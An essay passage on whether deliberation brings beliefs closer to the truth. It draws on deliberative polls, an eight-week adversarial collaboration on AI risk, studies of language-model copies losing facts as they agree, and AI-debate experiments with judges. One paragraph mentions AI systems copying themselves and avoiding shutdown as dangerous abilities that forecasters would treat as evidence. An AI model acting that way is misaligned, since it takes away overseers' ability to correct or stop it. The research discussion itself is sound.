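If she had instead drifted from 0.7 to 0.6, she might have been overconfident at first, or too easily shaken by objections later. Careless answers produce the same pattern, because someone who picks 9 out of 10 without much thought will probably pick a lower number next time, even if her opinion hasn't changed. This effect was very strong in the deliberative polls. Goyal and colleagues measured how consistently high scorers moved down and low scorers moved up. The measure would be 0.71 if every answer were random. It was 0.58 and 0.53 in the control groups, and 0.59 and 0.56 among people who had taken part in discussions. Discussion may have softened extreme opinions a little, but most of the apparent softening happened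 without it.

A reasoner whose beliefs show no drift can still reason badly. A person who starts at 0.5 and tosses a coin to decide whether to move to 0.9 or 0.1 has an expected change of zero, but she has learned nothing. The volunteers who became far too sure within four minutes had a similar problem. Their beliefs moved in both directions, so a test for drift towards one answer might have missed it. Detecting that kind of error requires comparing their beliefs with the truth, or comparing the total movement in their beliefs with what a Bayesian could expect.

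### Eight weeks on one disagreement

An hour may be too short. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven sceptics were nine "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and two experts. The other eleven, all experts, were much more concerned. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

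The median sceptic's probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. In percentage points, the gap shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. In odds, the concerned median started about 330 times as high as the sceptical one and ended about 210 times as high. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project. Some of the narrowing may have happened without any further thought, because the organisers chose people for their strong disagreement, and people with extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones when asked again.

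Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. In Bayesian terms, the groups had different priors and gave different weight to the same kinds of argument, so no theorem guarantees that they would agree.

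The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. So they expected to keep disagreeing even after seeing some of the most informative near-term evidence they could think of.

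How much the two groups disagreed also depended on the question. When the organisers asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Someone who saw only those figures would think the groups nearly agreed.

Their accuracy so far wouldn't settle the dispute either. The project followed an earlier tournament with 169 participants, in which superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Even if one group had clearly done better on short-term questions, its forecasts for 2100 wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

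This is one small project on one topic, and the world wasn't static, because AI kept developing while the participants talked. Philosophy would be a better test, since its questions depend much less on news. One commenter on the results described academic philosophy as full of arguments with plausible premises that convince the people who make them but don't lead the field to agree. This is only an impression, but it fits the idea that people can understand each other's arguments for a long time without converging.

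### Can language models agree and know less?

Developers often treat agreement among several copies of a language model as a sign that their discussion worked. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models retain the relevant facts as they come to agree. They used 710 moral disputes from Reddit on which human readers were divided, and 1,044 issues from news articles. For each one, a language model broke the background into short facts and marked those that could change someone's judgment. They then gave each model in the discussion some of the facts and a starting position of "yes" or "no", and ran three rounds of discussion.

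The table shows the share of these critical facts that at least one model still mentioned when every model could read all the others' contributions.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, moral disputes | 79% | 60% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1, news | 66% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 3, moral disputes | 93% | 85% | 77% |
| Gemini 3, news | 85% | 73% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5, moral disputes | 95% | 85% | 78% |
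| Qwen 3.5, news | 92% | 80% | 72% |

GPT-4.1 lost more facts when the models passed messages along a chain or through a tree, with losses reaching about 72% on the news issues. The losses also showed no sign of stopping. On the moral disputes, GPT-4.1 lost between a fifth and a quarter of the remaining facts in every round.

The models' positions became more alike and ended up much less divided than those of people in real online discussions. Wan and colleagues also found that the final positions stayed close to the underlying model's default views. This suggests that the models agreed partly because they were copies of the same system, rather than because they had combined their evidence.

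The measure counts only what the models write in each round, so a fact may disappear because everyone has accepted it and no one needs to repeat it. But the researchers also found that the surviving facts could give a misleading picture of an issue, so at least some of the losses did harm. The exact percentages are less reliable than the downward trend, because the three human annotators who checked which facts were critical agreed with one another only moderately.

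A group can reach full agreement without becoming more accurate. In an invented model, five agents answer a yes/no question, each with an independent 60% chance of being right. In every round, each agent adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group, possibly its own. If three agents are right now, the expected number right after the next round is also three. The share of right answers is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected value in the next round equals its current value. Eventually all five agree, and they are right 60% of the time, the same as a single agent. A majority vote before talking would have been right 68% of the time.

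For an ideal Bayesian, it is her belief in "yes" that is a martingale, whether or not "yes" is true. Her belief in the true answer tends to rise. If her belief is now p and will be p′ after more thought, then by her own reckoning

E(p′, given that the answer is "yes") = E(p′²)/p ≥ p.

The mathematician who spent a week looking for a flaw in the argument for Goldbach's conjecture expected to end with a probability of 0.8 on average, but about 0.84 if the conjecture is true. Effective deliberation should therefore bring people closer to the truth on average, even though they can't predict which way they will move. The five agents fail this test because they copy right and wrong answers equally readily. Discussion could help them only if right answers were more persuasive than wrong ones.

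### Does debate help a judge?

Experiments with a judge try to measure whether true answers are more persuasive. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, these experiments usually ask a judge about a short story that she hasn't read. Two debaters who have read it defend different answers and can show her verified quotations. For comparison, other judges hear from a single adviser, who has a 50% chance of being assigned to argue for the wrong answer.

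In an experiment with competitive debaters from New York University, judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after hearing from one adviser, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Debate had the same advantage in later experiments with language models as debaters, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. This suggests that skill in this setting helps the honest side more than the dishonest one.

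The advantage may depend on the quotations, which let a debater prove things that the judge couldn't otherwise check. Debate didn't help when researchers at DeepMind tried it on exam-style questions without a source text, using a weaker language model as the judge. In a static world such as mathematics or philosophy, there is often no text to quote, although a debater may be able to point to a single step that the judge can check herself. The models in these experiments are several generations old, so newer ones might do better or worse.

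These experiments varied the debaters' skill rather than the debate's length. They show that debate can make a judge more accurate, but not whether her verdict would have changed again if the debate had continued.

### Minutes against decades

The studies recorded volunteers' beliefs in the static task for about four minutes, debaters' beliefs for at most two days, and forecasters' beliefs for eight weeks. The language models had three rounds. Kempe's faulty proof stood for eleven years and Euler's conjecture for 197, so even an eight-week study would have been too short to observe either reversal.

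Having many participants doesn't make up for a short study. Suppose researchers follow a thousand confident answers for another four minutes and see no reversals. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% sure that the chance of a reversal in four minutes is below about 0.3%. But a working year of 2,000 hours contains 30,000 periods of four minutes. If the chance were just under 0.3% in each, a belief could reverse nearly 90 times that year. To rule this out, the researchers would have to assume that reversals become rarer as people go on thinking, which is what they were trying to find out.

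Most of the studies also measured beliefs too few times to show how they changed during the debate. With only a first and a last answer, a belief that moved once and stayed looks the same as one that swung ten times. A better study would record each person's belief many times on a question with a known answer, without telling them whether they were right. It would also need a control group that answered the same number of times without hearing any arguments, since repeated questioning also changes people's answers.

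Language models make some of this easier because researchers can have one work on a question for far longer than any volunteer would, record its belief at every step, and restart it from the same point hundreds of times. They could then count how often a belief that had been stable for a given time was later reversed. To know which beliefs ended up right, they would have to use questions that someone has already answered, and beliefs may settle soonest on those questions.
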